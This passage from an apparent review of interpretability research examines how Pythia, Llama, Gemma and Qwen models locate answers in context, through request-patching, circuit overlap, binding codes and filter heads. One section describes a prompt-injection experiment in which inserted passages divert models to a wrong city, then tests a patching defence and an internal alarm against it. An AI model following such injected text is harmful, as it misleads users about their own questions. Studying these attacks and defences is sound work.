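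The advantage depended on having a good causal model. On ordinary questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, the method scored 0.785 and confidence scored 0.810. The questions share little except their format, so the causal model leaves out most of what the network has to do.

High interchange accuracy didn't guarantee good predictions either. Some representations in earlier layers had strong causal effects but poorly predicted whether the answer would be right. Huang and colleagues think the model computes them easily whether or not it answers correctly. The request could well be a variable of this kind. A model may correctly identify that the question asks for a city and then pick the wrong city from a long text. We would then learn nothing about the error from a successful request-patch.

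These results also suggest that excluding unsolved tasks could bias the analysis. If a known mechanism tends to be present when a model is right and absent when it is wrong, then selecting for accuracy partly selects for the mechanism.

### One trusted prompt

Variengien and Winsor also tried to control a model's behaviour. Their example was a simple form of prompt injection, in which text inside a document diverts the model from the user's question. The prompts asked for the city where a story was set, but a passage inserted between the story and the question pointed to a different city. One kind of passage misled the small model, Pythia-410m, and another misled the large one, Pythia-12b. A third kind, used as a control, affected neither model.

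If the passage works by changing the request at the last token, then restoring the request should restore the answer. To test this, Variengien and Winsor took one clean prompt that a person could check and copied its last-token vector at $L_2$ into every other prompt. The city in the clean prompt's story was never a possible answer in the other prompts, so copying that city couldn't count as success.

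| Model | Inserted passage | Accuracy without patch | Accuracy with patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410m | None | 97% | 100% |
| Pythia-410m | Misleads the small model | 0% | 70.5% |
| Pythia-410m | Misleads the large model | 84% | 100% |
| Pythia-410m | Control | 100% | 100% |
| Pythia-12b | None | 100% | 98% |
| Pythia-12b | Misleads the small model | 90.5% | 89.5% |
| Pythia-12b | Misleads the large model | 15.5% | 97.5% |
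| Pythia-12b | Control | 100% | 98.5% |

For Pythia-12b, the patch almost completely removed the effect of the misleading passage and lowered the model's score on the other prompts by one or two points. This is good evidence that the passage misled the model before the later layers began to retrieve. With the patch, Pythia-410m still gave the wrong answer in nearly 30% of cases. The patch replaces only the request, so the later layers can still retrieve a city from the misleading passage, which remains in the context.

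The experiment is a narrower test of the two-step account than it appears from the numbers. Every prompt asked for the city, so the copied vector only had to carry one fixed instruction. The experiment also covered just two models and a few passages. Variengien and Winsor didn't compare the patch with other defences, such as asking the question a second time, which might have helped too.

They also tried to use patching as an alarm. If a model is answering the question properly, exchanging its request with the trusted prompt's should make no difference. They therefore flagged a prompt in either of two cases:

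- The trusted request changed the model's answer to the suspicious prompt.
- The suspicious prompt's request changed the model's answer to the trusted prompt.

When the inserted passage pointed to a wrong city, this caught 94% of the prompts that used the passage aimed at Pythia-12b and falsely flagged 6% of clean prompts. For Pythia-410m and the passage aimed at it, this caught 80% and falsely flagged 16% of clean prompts.

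A passage that happens to name the right city is a harder case. The model answers correctly, but possibly for the wrong reason, and only an internal check could reveal this. Patching in the trusted request can't help, because the answer is already correct, but patching in the other direction could, because the trusted prompt contains no misleading passage to follow. But the alarm flagged only 36% of these prompts in Pythia-12b, compared with 21% of prompts with the harmless control passage. In Pythia-410m it flagged 6% of them, a lower rate than the 16% of clean prompts it flagged by mistake.

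This failure may mean that the alarm is too weak to detect that the model followed the passage. It could also mean that the model did answer the question in most of these cases, because the story and the passage supported the same city and so didn't compete. Variengien and Winsor had assumed that a passage that dominates when it disagrees with the story also dominates when the two agree, but they later doubted this. Without an independent way to tell which route the model took, the experiment can't measure how often the alarm was wrong.

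## Which heads and MLPs do the retrieving

Request-patching places retrieval in the later layers at the last token. It can't show which heads and MLPs in those layers retrieve the answer, because the patch changes the input to all of them. Variengien and Winsor therefore examined the individual components of one model, Pythia-2.8b, on the question-answering task. They didn't find a small group of heads that fetches the answer in every story, as would be expected if retrieval were modular at every scale.

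### Measuring a component's direct effect

The study covers only the end of the process, where components write the answer into the output. Variengien and Winsor used path patching to replace what one component sends directly to the output with what it sends on another, "corrupted" prompt. They added questions about the season and the time of day to the three usual ones (name, job and city).

They scored how strongly the model prefers a token $t$, normally the right answer, to the answers to the other questions about the same story:

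$$\mathrm{Metric}(x,t) = \mathbb{E}_{R' \neq R}\big[\pi_t(x) - \pi_{R'(C)}(x)\big]$$

Here $x$ is a prompt with context $C$ and request $R$, and $\pi_t(x)$ is the logit of token $t$. For a request for the city in the Valencia story, the score is the average gap between the logit of "Valencia" and the logits of "Christopher", "veterinarian", the season and the time of day. The direct effect of a component $c$ is the drop in this score when the corrupted signal replaces the real one on the path from $c$ to the output:

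$$\mathrm{DE}(c,x,t) = \mathrm{Metric}(x,t) - \mathbb{E}_{x_{cor}}\Big[\mathrm{Metric}\big(x,t \mid [c \to \pi] \leftarrow [c \to \pi](x_{cor})\big)\Big]$$

Dividing this by the total effect gives a share that can be compared between prompts. The total effect is the drop when corrupted signals replace all the direct connections at once.

The corrupted prompt is a random prompt with a different question, so a head scores highly if it fetches the city only when the question asks for it, and about zero if it copies every detail of the story equally whatever the question. But a component that raises *all* city names whenever the question asks for a city also scores highly, without using the story. Variengien and Winsor say that their definition doesn't count such components, yet the printed formula gives them a positive score, because they favour "Valencia" over "Christopher" on the real prompt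 and not on the corrupted one. A high direct effect therefore doesn't prove that a component helped to find the answer in the story. This matters because the largest direct effects came from MLPs in late layers, and an MLP can't read the story's tokens directly.

### Different components for different prompts

For each prompt, Variengien and Winsor listed the components responsible for more than 3% of the total effect. They measured how much the lists for different prompts overlapped. They also measured the same prompts repeatedly to find out how much of the variation came from the random choice of corrupted prompts.

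| Lists compared | Average overlap |
|---|---|
| Same prompt, averaged over 20 corrupted prompts | 83% |
| Same prompt, averaged over 3 corrupted prompts | 73% |
| Two prompts that ask for the time of day | 56% |
| Two prompts that ask for the season | 43% |
| Two prompts that ask for the name | 33% |
| Two prompts that ask for the job | 28% |
| Two prompts that ask for the city | 23% |
| Any two prompts | 18% |

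Measurement noise can't explain the fall from 83% to 18%. Differences in the question explain part of it, but even prompts that all ask for the city share less than a quarter of their top components.

On the city prompts, Variengien and Winsor found heads that act for a single city. Head 9 in layer 22 attends to the city and raises its logit when the question asks for the city and the answer is Cusco. Its direct contribution is insignificant for other cities. Head 3 in layer 20 does the same for Valencia.

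Variengien and Winsor therefore concluded that modularity holds for layers but not for components. Request-patching shows that request and context can be separated at the level of layers, but the Cusco head's contribution depends on both the request and a detail of the story. They suggest that the tidy large-scale pattern emerges from many small mechanisms that respond to superficial features of the prompt, though they describe the case study as preliminary.

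The 18% overlap is harder to interpret than the city-specific heads, because the lists don't include how much each component contributes. Suppose two late MLPs supply 60% of the total effect on every prompt, and ten heads contribute between 2% and 4% each. If five of these heads pass the 3% threshold on one prompt and the other five pass it on another, the two lists share only 2 of 12 components, or 17%, even though the same two MLPs supply most of the effect both times. Variengien and Winsor found that the direct effects varied widely between prompts, so the real differences are probably larger than in this example, but we can't tell that from the overlap alone.

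The evidence for city-specific heads also has limits. ORION's stories use at most five cities, so "only Cusco" means only Cusco among those cities. The head might also respond to other Peruvian cities, or to names with similar tokenisation. A head with no direct effect on a Valencia prompt could still contribute to the output through a later MLP.

### Does request-patching trigger the natural mechanism?

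In Variengien and Winsor's control, patching a request for the name into prompts that asked for the season produced direct effects close to those on reference prompts, which asked for the name in the same stories. After the patch, heads that had attended to the season and raised its logit stopped doing so, and other heads began to attend to the name and raise its logit.

After the patch, the top components overlapped by 57% with those on the matching reference prompt, compared with 33% for two unrelated prompts about the name and 83% for repeated measurements of one prompt. The patched model therefore seems to use roughly the natural mechanism.

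Variengien and Winsor then tested whether attention alone could account for the result. They left the last token's vector unchanged and instead forced every head to distribute its attention over the story as it would on the reference prompt.

| | Request-patching | Attention patching |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the name | 0.69 | 0.14 |
| Probability of the season | almost 0 | 0.06 |
| Change in the heads' direct effect | −11% | +9% |
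| Change in the MLPs' direct effect | +5% | −26% |
| Overlap with the reference prompt's top components | 57% | 56% |

With attention patching, the heads attended to the right word, and their direct effect was, if anything, stronger than normal. But the model still gave the name a probability of only 0.14, and about 80% of the probability went to words other than the name or the season. Directing the heads to the right word is therefore not enough. The last row also gives a reason to be cautious about overlap as a measure, since overlap barely differs between an intervention that worked and one that mostly failed.

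The missing contribution seems to come from the MLPs. Variengien and Winsor speculate that late MLPs correct errors. After attention patching, the heads deliver a name while the request in the prompt is still for the season, and the MLPs might detect this mismatch and make the name less likely. Request-patching replaces the request at the last token, which would hide the mismatch. They cite earlier evidence that MLPs can correct a model's own errors, but say that further experiments are needed to show whether this happens here.

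A simpler explanation is that some late MLPs raise the logits of names in general whenever the last token carries a request for a name. After attention patching, the last token still carries a request for the season, so these MLPs would not raise the name's logit. To distinguish the two explanations, we can compare the MLPs' contribution to the name's logit after attention patching with their contribution on the unpatched season prompt. It should be lower after patching if the MLPs actively suppress the name, and about the same if they merely fail to raise its logit.

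### Different circuits that do the same job

Bayat Makou and colleagues asked whether circuits that differ in structure also differ in mechanism. In their task, a prompt contains five words, a target word, ten unrelated words and then the first five words again, and the model has to produce the target. They sorted common English words into four bands by how often they occur in Pythia's training data, and added a control condition that sampled words from all the bands in proportion to their frequency. They ran ACDC, the greedy pruning algorithm, on five Pythia models, three times per condition with fresh prompts, which produced the 75 circuits.

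The overlap between two circuits is the number of connections they share divided by the number that appear in at least one of them. Circuits from the same band overlapped slightly more than circuits from different bands, a statistically reliable difference in every model. Based on structure alone, the models seem to use partly different circuits for rare and common words.

To see whether the differences matter, Bayat Makou and colleagues started from the connections found in all five conditions. They added the connections found in only one condition, $b$, and measured the gain in accuracy on that condition, $\Delta_b$, and on each other condition $b'$, $\Delta_{b \to b'}$. Transfer efficiency is the average gain elsewhere divided by the gain at home:

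$$\mathrm{TE}(b) = \frac{\frac{1}{4}\sum_{b' \neq b} \Delta_{b \to b'}}{\Delta_b}$$

A value near 1 means that the supposedly specialised connections help everywhere.

| Model | Overlap, same band | Overlap, different bands | Transfer efficiency | Circuit accuracy kept by connections found in all five conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70m | 0.80 | 0.76 | 81% | 71% |
| Pythia-160m | 0.59 | 0.56 | 93% | 67% |
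| Pythia-410m | 0.45 | 0.43 | 96% | 53% |
| Pythia-1b | 0.48 | 0.47 | 94% | 45% |
| Pythia-1.4b | 0.39 | 0.37 | 97% | 14% |

In Pythia-1.4b, two circuits for the same kind of input share only 39% of their connections, yet they work equally well on each other's prompts. Only 1% to 2% of the connections unique to one condition appeared in all three runs, so most of them appear to be artifacts of the search. When several routes work well enough, small differences in the prompts can determine which one the algorithm keeps.

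As the last column shows, it is misleading to define the core strictly as the connections found in all five conditions. Those connections preserve little of the larger models' accuracy. Adding the connections found in at least three of the five conditions closes 99% or more of the remaining gap in every model above 70 million parameters. In all of these models, heads with the standard induction pattern, which attend from the end of the prompt to the word to be copied, are concentrated in the strict core.

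A small home advantage of 1.6 to 2.9 percentage points remained. It disappeared when Bayat Makou and colleagues replaced the removed signals with zeros instead of signals from other prompts, but zeros also left the larger models close to chance, where a difference of that size would be hard to see. They also swapped the last token's vector between prompts from different bands, and the model almost always produced the source prompt's target word. This result adds little because the swap worked best in late layers, where the vector already contains the answer.

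### Source-level and edge-level evaluation

The way a researcher evaluates a circuit can hide such differences. Suppose ten later components receive a head's output, but the discovered circuit includes only one of these connections. Edge-level evaluation keeps that connection intact and replaces the signals on the other nine, whereas source-level evaluation keeps all ten because the head belongs to the circuit.

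In Pythia-1.4b, the connections shared by all five conditions were about 12% accurate at the edge level and about 97% accurate at the source level, a difference of 85 percentage points. In the smallest model, the difference was 22 points. Source-level evaluation therefore makes an incomplete circuit look nearly perfect, and we learn little about the connections that distinguish two circuits by comparing them at that level.

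Variengien and Winsor's lists avoid this problem because each direct effect covers only the connection from a component to the output. But the lists also leave out everything a component does through other components.

### A check that the method can find real differences

To check that their method doesn't always find broad transfer, Bayat Makou and colleagues also built a test case with two mechanisms. They trained ten small transformers on prompts that begin with one of two cue tokens. After the first cue, the model has to find an earlier occurrence of the final token and answer with the token that followed it. After the second, it has to answer from a table memorised in training rather than from the prompt.

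Seven of the ten models learned both rules. In six of those, disabling attention heads damaged the copying rule but not the memorised one, while disabling MLPs did the reverse. In these six, circuits for the same rule overlapped by 0.79 and transferred almost perfectly, whereas circuits for different rules overlapped by 0.21 (0.14 would be expected from their sizes alone) and had a transfer efficiency of −6%. The method can therefore detect separate mechanisms, at least in tiny models where the separation is clean.

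Results were similar to copying on a second task, where the model had to choose "is" or "are" to match a subject, with a distracting noun in between. Transfer efficiency between the three bands with matched word lengths was 94% to 99%, and connections shared by at least three of the five conditions recovered nearly all of the circuits' accuracy.

### What low overlap can and can't establish

These results weaken the inference that an 18% overlap means Pythia-2.8b uses different mechanisms. They don't refute it, because the copying tasks are too different from ORION's. The copying prompts all contain the same kind of request, and only the words change. ORION's prompts vary the question, the story and the phrasing, and answering them involves interpreting a question.

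The copying experiment was also very unlikely to find a head like the Cusco head. Each frequency band contains 703 words, so a head used for only one word would matter on roughly one prompt in 700, and ACDC would probably remove it. The circuits left after pruning still reached 88% to 96% accuracy in the four larger models. For plain copying, then, general-purpose components are enough for most words, but nobody has shown this for questions about stories.

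In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) searched GPT-2 for subgraphs that can complete a sentence with the name that isn't repeated, even with every other connection set to zero. They then searched again with a penalty for reusing the first subgraph's connections. The two subgraphs had 1,158 and 1,289 connections and shared only 96, an overlap of 4.1%, but both chose the right name every time. The same approach produced a working subgraph of three connections, and they could still find good subgraphs after removing any one of the three.

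They conclude that a task has many valid circuits and that none of them is *the* mechanism. However, one of their controls makes it doubtful that the two subgraphs are independent routes. When they removed the first subgraph and kept everything else, accuracy fell to 46%, about chance for a choice between two names. Yet 93% of the second subgraph remained, and the complete second subgraph scores 100% on its own. Either the 96 connections it shares with the first are essential to it, or the other connections they kept interfere with it. A search over some 32,000 on-off switches may also assemble subgraphs that work in isolation but play no separate role in the intact model. The result is strong evidence that working circuits can have little overlap, but weaker evidence about how the model normally operates.

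The amount of overlap also depends on whether MLPs are counted whole or as individual neurons. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) used an attribution method to find the top 10% of components for each prompt, across six tasks and five models of 2 to 4 billion parameters. They then measured the share of each prompt's circuit made up of components that appear in the circuits of at least half of the prompts for that task. The median share was 89% when the units were heads and whole MLPs, and 4% when they were individual MLP neurons.

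The 89% does not contradict Variengien and Winsor's 18%, because the two figures measure different things. Li and Subramani counted indirect effects as well as direct ones, and compared each prompt's circuit with a majority list instead of with another prompt's circuit. The second difference alone can change the figure substantially. If two prompts each draw nine of their ten components from a majority list of twelve, reuse is 90%, but the two circuits may share only 6 of their 14 distinct components, or 43%. The choice of attribution method matters at least as much. Two methods applied to the same task gave circuits that overlapped by only 0.23, which is less than the overlap between one method's circuits for two different tasks.

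### Circuits that fail to transfer

Other work from 2026 shows that the opposite assumption, one mechanism per task, is also unsafe. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* first deliberately mixed two tasks, addition and finding which object is in a box. In Llama-3.1-8B, the addition circuit failed on the box task, with a faithfulness of −0.17 (1 matches the full model), and the box circuit scored 0.12 on addition. A single circuit found from an equal mixture of the tasks scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on boxes. Of its connections, 28% were in both of the separate circuits, 15% were only in the addition circuit and 55% were only in the box circuit.

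The study then compared variants of the same task, such as questions about the first or the eighth object in a list. It counted a transfer as failed only if the transferred circuit scored lower than the variant's own circuit by more than the noise between prompt samples. Of 136 pairs of variants, 43 transferred in both directions, 86 in one direction and 7 in neither. In Qwen2.5-7B, the circuit for retrieving the first object scored 0.93 on its own prompts and 0.27 on prompts about the eighth, which differ only in the position of the answer.

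Overlap predicted transfer poorly here as well. Median overlap was 0.54 for pairs that transferred both ways, 0.55 for pairs that transferred one way, and 0.45 for pairs that failed both ways. Bayat Makou and colleagues' circuits overlapped by as little as 0.37 yet transferred almost completely, so no overlap threshold would sort all these cases correctly.

The proposed remedy is to group prompts by their attribution scores and then find one circuit per group. In all seven pairs that failed both ways, the grouping mostly separated the two variants without access to their labels. For the other pairs, the groups' circuits were not consistently more distinct than circuits from random groups, so the method is useful mainly when the variants differ starkly.

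### A transfer test for the ORION prompts

Variengien and Winsor compared lists of components but didn't test whether one prompt's components could answer another prompt. A first version of that test needs almost no new experiments, because direct contributions to the logits roughly add up, apart from a normalisation step before the output. One could take the components listed for a Cusco prompt and add up their shares of the total effect on a Valencia prompt. If the sum is nearly as high as for the Valencia prompt's own list, the low overlap between the lists comes mostly from minor contributors.

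A full test would also cover indirect effects:

1. Write each story in several versions that differ only in the city, including cities outside ORION's list, and ask for the city.
2. For each city, search for the important connections several times, with different stories each time.
3. Run each set of connections on new stories about every city. Replace the signals on all other connections with signals from prompts that ask a different question.
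4. Compare the results with those of a second set found for the same city, and with random sets of the same size.

If the model answers Valencia prompts about as well with the Cusco connections as with the Valencia connections, the structural differences are incidental. If it does worse with the Cusco connections, and the gap is larger than the gap between two sets of connections for the same city, some of the mechanism is specific to the city. Repeating the test with different questions instead of different cities would show whether the model uses separate mechanisms to retrieve a name and a job.

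The scoring needs care because *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* found recovery gaps, cases in which the standard score ranks the worse of two circuits higher. In 60 of the 100 selected cases, restoring about 5% of the groups of replaced signals, typically the inputs to a single component, was enough to reverse the wrong ranking. With signals from other prompts as replacements, the circuit wrongly ranked higher was on average only about 1 to 2 percentage points worse on the language-model tasks. With zeros as replacements, the average loss reached 12 points for one discovery method. A large failure of transfer would therefore be meaningful, but a difference of a point or two would not. The test should also count correct answers, not just measure how closely the output probabilities match.

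Even after a clear failure, the Cusco and Valencia heads might belong to different mechanisms, or they might carry out the same operation on different words. Request-patching favours the second explanation, since a request formed while the model read about one city also works on a story about another. One could test this directly by patching the request from the Valencia prompt into the Cusco prompt and checking whether head 9 in layer 22 becomes active.

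## What the last token carries: a request, a position or a pointer

When a patched model answers "Cusco", the copied vector must have held enough information to find the city in a story it didn't come from. It might have held the request itself, "the city", leaving the later layers to work out which word is the city. It might instead have held something that happens to lead to the same word, such as "the first detail in the story", in which case the model has already finished searching and only has to read out a word. The two-step account doesn't distinguish these cases, so we need to know how models keep track of which items belong together.

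### Binding and ordering codes

*How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?* (Feng and Steinhardt, 2023) uses prompts in which Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand. A model learns in training that Bangkok is Thailand's capital, but only the prompt connects Bob with Thailand. The model therefore has to record that connection in its activations, a process called binding.

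Feng and Steinhardt proposed that the model gives both members of a pair the same label, for example label 0 for Alice and France and label 1 for Bob and Thailand. To answer a question about Bob, it looks for the country whose label matches Bob's. They hypothesised that the labels are vectors that the model simply adds to its representation of each word:

$$\Gamma_E(e,k) = f_E(e) + b_E(k), \qquad \Gamma_A(a,k) = f_A(a) + b_A(k)$$

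Here $e$ is a name, $a$ is a country and $k$ is the number of the pair. The $f$ terms represent the words themselves, and the $b$ terms are the labels.

They tested this in LLaMA-30B by estimating the difference between the two labels, then adding and subtracting it to swap the countries' labels without changing the countries. The model's accuracy on the original questions fell from at least 99% to at most 3%, because it connected Alice with Thailand and Bob with France. Swapping the names' labels instead had the same effect. Swapping the labels on both the names and the countries restored accuracy to at least 97%, and random vectors of the same length had no effect.

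The labels follow the order in which the prompt mentions the pairs, but they are not token positions. When Feng and Steinhardt changed the position encodings so that the two names effectively traded places, the answers barely changed. The model seems to encode the order of mention in the vector's content, which stays the same when the position encoding changes.

The labels also work across tasks. In prompts with three pairs, accuracy was 88% with labels estimated from the same task, and 87% with labels from prompts that list all the names before all the countries. Labels from a task about coloured shapes gave 71%, compared with 31% for random vectors. Labels from short biographies transferred much less well, at 47%. Feng and Steinhardt also found a question-answering task where the model bound items differently.

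### The lookback mechanism

*Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) describes a mechanism, called a lookback, that a model could use to answer a question from such labels. It relies on ordering IDs, codes that record whether a character, object or state comes first or second in the story.

1. The model copies a code to two places in the text.
2. At the earlier place, the copy acts as an address. It sits beside information that might be useful later, called the payload.
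3. At the later place, the copy acts as a pointer. An attention head turns it into a query.
4. The query matches the address, and the head brings the payload forward.

Prakash and colleagues gave Llama-3-70B-Instruct stories in which two characters each fill a container with a drink. Suppose Bob pours beer, Carla then pours coffee, and the question is what Carla believes her container holds. According to the paper, the model answers with two lookbacks at the last token. The first uses the ordering codes for Carla and her container to fetch the code for the drink, "second drink". The second uses that code to fetch the word "coffee".

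To test this, they took a source story with the same question in which Carla acts first and the drinks are new, so that the right answer is "tea". They then copied the last token's vector into the original story. Each kind of content predicts a different output:

- If the vector carries the request, the answer stays "coffee", because both prompts ask the same question.
- If it carries "first drink", the answer becomes "beer".
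- If it carries the finished answer, the output is "tea".

Patches at layers 34 to 52 consistently produced "beer", and patches after layer 56 produced "tea" in all 80 cases. These results show a middle phase followed by a late phase, as in ORION. By layer 34, however, the last token identified the drink by its place in the story, so the middle phase is not request-patching.

### Three mechanisms and one pair of prompts

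Stories with two characters only need the codes "first" and "second". Gur-Arieh and colleagues asked whether the positional account still holds when a prompt contains up to 20 groups of items. They tested it against the lexical and reflexive mechanisms with prompt pairs like the following. The target prompt says that Ann loves ale, Joe jam, Pete pie and Tim tea, and asks what Tim loves. The source prompt puts Ann second, says she loves pie and asks about her. If the model answers "jam" after the patch, the vector carried Ann's place in the list (positional). If it answers "ale", as the two-step account predicts, the vector carried her name (lexical). If it answers "pie", the vector carried a pointer to her item (reflexive).

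Gur-Arieh and colleagues ran patches of this kind on nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters. They tested all nine on two tasks, and Gemma 2 2B and Qwen2.5 7B on all ten tasks. With 20 groups, the positional mechanism alone determined the answer when the source vector pointed to the very beginning or end of the list. For groups in the middle, it accounted for only about 20% of the model's answers. Many of the other answers were the lexical or reflexive item, or an item close to the group that the position indicated. Positional information seems to become less precise in the middle of a list. The pattern barely changed when they padded shorter lists to the same length, so the number of groups matters more than the number of tokens.

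### Mixing the three mechanisms

They then built a causal model that combines all three mechanisms. It gives each group $i$ a score:

$$Y_i = w_{\text{pos}}\,\mathcal{N}\big(i \mid i_P, \sigma(i_P)^2\big) + w_{\text{lex}}[i_L]\,\mathbf{1}\{i = i_L\} + w_{\text{ref}}[i_R]\,\mathbf{1}\{i = i_R\}$$

The indices $i_P$, $i_L$ and $i_R$ are the groups that the positional, lexical and reflexive mechanisms point to. The positional term is a bell curve that can be wider in the middle of the list. The other two terms each add to the score of one group only. To measure how well the model's predicted probabilities matched Gemma 2 2B's on a task about a music festival, they used a similarity score on which 1 is a perfect match. These are averages over the three roles that the wanted item can have:

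| Causal model | Similarity |
|---|---|
| All three mechanisms | 0.95 |
| All three, but with an exact position instead of a bell curve | 0.85 |
| Bell curve alone | 0.76 |
| Lexical and reflexive mechanisms, no position | 0.67 |
| All groups equally likely | 0.50 |
| Exact position alone | 0.44 |

Gur-Arieh and colleagues emphasise the comparison between 0.95 and 0.44, which is a little unfair to the positional account. The positional model that scores 0.44 puts all its probability on one group, so it does badly whenever the network picks a neighbouring one. Position alone reaches 0.76 when the model spreads its probability over nearby groups. The combined model also has 44 adjustable parameters for a list of 20, and it predicts averages over 150 patches, so it may not predict the response to a single patch equally well. Even so, no single mechanism comes close to 0.95.

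In an ordinary prompt, all three mechanisms lead to the same item. The patches make them lead to different items, which shows how much weight each one has. These weights depend on the text. When Gur-Arieh and colleagues put more filler sentences between the groups, the lexical mechanism weakened. With 10,000 tokens of filler, positional information almost disappeared for the first half of the list, apart from the first group. They suggest this might be why models tend to miss information in the middle of long prompts. The balance between the lexical and reflexive mechanisms also depends on where the wanted item is in its group. In groups of three, the reflexive mechanism matters more when the item comes first, the lexical one matters more when it comes last, and both contribute when it is in the middle.

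### Why the name in the question may not be enough

The lexical mechanism can't work when the wanted item comes before the item in the question. If a prompt says "Tim loves tea" and asks who loves tea, the answer is "Tim". But the model processed "Tim" before it reached "tea", so the vector at "Tim" contains nothing about tea, and a search for "the item paired with tea" can't match it.

The reflexive mechanism avoids this problem. When the model reaches "tea" in the list, it can store a pointer to "Tim" in that position's vector. Later, it copies this pointer to the word "tea" in the question and then to the last token, where it uses the pointer to find "Tim". This takes an extra retrieval step, but each step reads only from earlier positions.

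If the question is what Tim loves, the model doesn't need this detour, because "tea" comes after "Tim" and its vector can already hold Tim's name. Gur-Arieh and colleagues confirmed the difference by blocking attention in Gemma 2 2B. When the answer came first, accuracy fell to 6% if the question's key word couldn't attend to its earlier occurrence and the token after it in layers 8 to 12. The model was still 90% accurate when the answer came second and they blocked the key word from attending to any of the listed items at any layer.

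To check that "pie" comes from a pointer and not from a copied answer, Gur-Arieh and colleagues used a second version of the source, in which Ann loves cod, a food that doesn't appear in the target. Patching in a finished answer would make the model output "cod", but patching in a pointer would not, because the target has no "cod" to point to. When they patched the last layer before retrieval, the model did not output the source's answer. It did when they patched one layer later, so the model can name an item that isn't in the prompt. The patch at the earlier layer must therefore have carried a pointer.

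Most of this information reaches the last token through the question's key word. When Gur-Arieh and colleagues blocked attention from the last token to that word in layers 11 to 16, accuracy fell from 98% to 37%. It fell to 8% when they also blocked attention to the token after the key word. Part of the search may therefore be finished before the last token is involved.

### From the question to the image in Qwen3-VL

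Gandikota and colleagues traced such an early search through individual attention heads in Qwen3-VL-8B, the vision-language model that names the letter inside a particular shape in a strip of panels. At layers 23 to 29, the model's last token carries a resolved pointer, which already identifies the panel, and almost never carries the request.

The model matches the request to the image at the word for the shape, such as "star". The queries of the heads there represent the wanted shape, and the keys they read from the image represent what each panel contains. Replacing the queries of eight heads therefore transfers the request. When a similar set of eight heads read the source image's keys instead, in 83.1% of cases the model still searched for the target's shape but chose the panel where that shape appeared in the source image. Replacing both queries and keys transferred the source's panel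 in 95.0% of cases. So the heads compute the pointer by comparing the question with the image.

Three groups of heads then take the pointer from the question to the answer:

| Heads | Where they act | What the patch replaces | Model reads the source's panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 binding heads, layers 15–21 | The word for the shape | Their outputs | 85.9% |
| 16 relay heads, mostly layers 19–23 | The last token | The values they read from earlier tokens | 87.5% |
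| 32 gaze heads, layers 19–34 | The last token | Their queries | 74.0% |

Random heads from the same layers almost never had this effect for the binding and gaze heads.

To test how the groups connect, Gandikota and colleagues transferred the source's pointer at the word for the shape, but made the relay heads read the target's original values. The model went back to the target's own answer in 99.8% of cases, so the pointer reaches the last token through the relay heads. When the researchers stopped these heads from reading the text altogether, the model was right in only 7.8% of cases.

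The gaze heads use the pointer to read the letter. When their queries were fixed at the target's original values, a pointer transferred earlier had almost no effect. But when Gandikota and colleagues blocked the gaze heads from attending to the image, the model was still right 88.2% of the time, because tokens between the shape word and the last token had also read the letter. Blocking both routes reduced accuracy to 2.6%.

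This is the most complete account so far of a model that resolves the request before the last token. But each strip has only four panels in a single row, so it is unusually convenient to identify an item by its position. Gandikota and colleagues found the same three groups of heads in Qwen3-VL models from 2 to 32 billion parameters, and the same binding heads also worked when the question specified a colour instead of a shape.

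### Filter heads

In other tasks, the last token does carry a request. Sen Sharma and colleagues gave Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct lists such as "Bus, Peach, Scooter, Phone, Pen" and found 79 "filter heads", under 2% of the model's attention heads, whose queries carry a selection rule such as "is a fruit". The keys hold each item's properties. When the researchers transferred the rule and also swapped the keys of the matching item and an unrelated one, the model chose the unrelated item in 78% of cases.

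The model depends heavily on these filter heads when it has to pick out one item. Disabling them reduced accuracy from 100% to 22.5%, while disabling the same number of random heads left it at 99.6%. When the model counts the matching items or checks whether there are any, it barely depends on the filter heads found for those tasks.

Sen Sharma and colleagues also tested the request against the position by patching the whole residual stream at the last two tokens. They compared the target item that matched the source's request with the item at the same place in the list as the source's answer. With the question after the list, the item that matched the request won in about 70% of cases in the best layers (roughly 30 to 55). The item at the same place also became more likely, but by a smaller amount. The filter heads' queries also carry a little positional information. Averaging the queries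 over versions of the source prompt with the answer in different places removed this information and raised the success rate by 7 to 10 points.

These layers are nearly the same as layers 34 to 52, where Prakash and colleagues found a positional pointer in Llama-3-70B-Instruct, an earlier model from the same family with the same number of layers. The task probably explains the difference. A peach is a fruit in any list, so the model can represent that property at the word "peach" regardless of the question or the other items. Whether coffee is Carla's drink depends entirely on the story, so the model has to use binding. The filter heads also did worse when the model had to recall a less obvious property. For people's nationality, they succeeded in 50% of cases, and in 63% when the prompt first told the model to recall it.

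When the question comes first, the model has already marked the matching items before the last token, so the last token only has to find the marked item and doesn't need to specify a fruit or a position. Sen Sharma and colleagues erased these marks by replacing the items' vectors with vectors from neutral text. Accuracy fell to 46% with the question first but stayed at 96% with the question last. When they planted a mark on the wrong item in a question-first prompt, the model chose that item. Filter-head queries from question-first prompts still selected the right item in question-last prompts in 40% of cases, so the last token does carry some of the request.

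### Does ORION rule out a positional pointer?

Request-patching, as Variengien and Winsor measured it, is evidence that the last token carries a request rather than a position only if copying a position would usually lead to a different item. This depends on whether the order of the items varies within a task.

| Domain (number of tasks) | Order of the items | Can it rule out a positional pointer? |
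|---|---|---|
| Question answering (3) | Sampled for each story | Probably |
| Induction (1) | Shuffled in each of five listings | Yes |
| Translation (3) | Apparently fixed, with one article per task and only the names changing | No |
| Variable binding (3) | Apparently fixed by the template | No |
| Type hints (3) | Apparently fixed by the template | No |
| Factual recall (2) | No list | Doesn't apply |

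In nine of the 15 tasks, the two explanations seem to predict the same output. The urban planner in the French translation task is always the fourth person in the English article, so a vector that carries "the fourth person" leads to the right name as reliably as one that carries the meaning of the sentence. Similarly, in the recipe, a vector that carries "the first ingredient" works as well as one that carries "flour".

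The stories are better evidence. Variengien and Winsor appear to have sampled the order from a list of three to five, so between a fifth and a third of random pairs should have the same order. If the other orders randomly put the wanted detail in one of six places, a positional pointer would succeed in about 33% to 44% of pairs. Pythia-2.8b succeeded about as often as it answers ordinary prompts correctly.

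Their defence against prompt injection supports the same conclusion. The trusted request came from a single story, in which the city has one fixed position, yet it worked in almost all the other stories without a misleading passage. The head that acts only when the city is Cusco evidently responds to the word, not just to its position.

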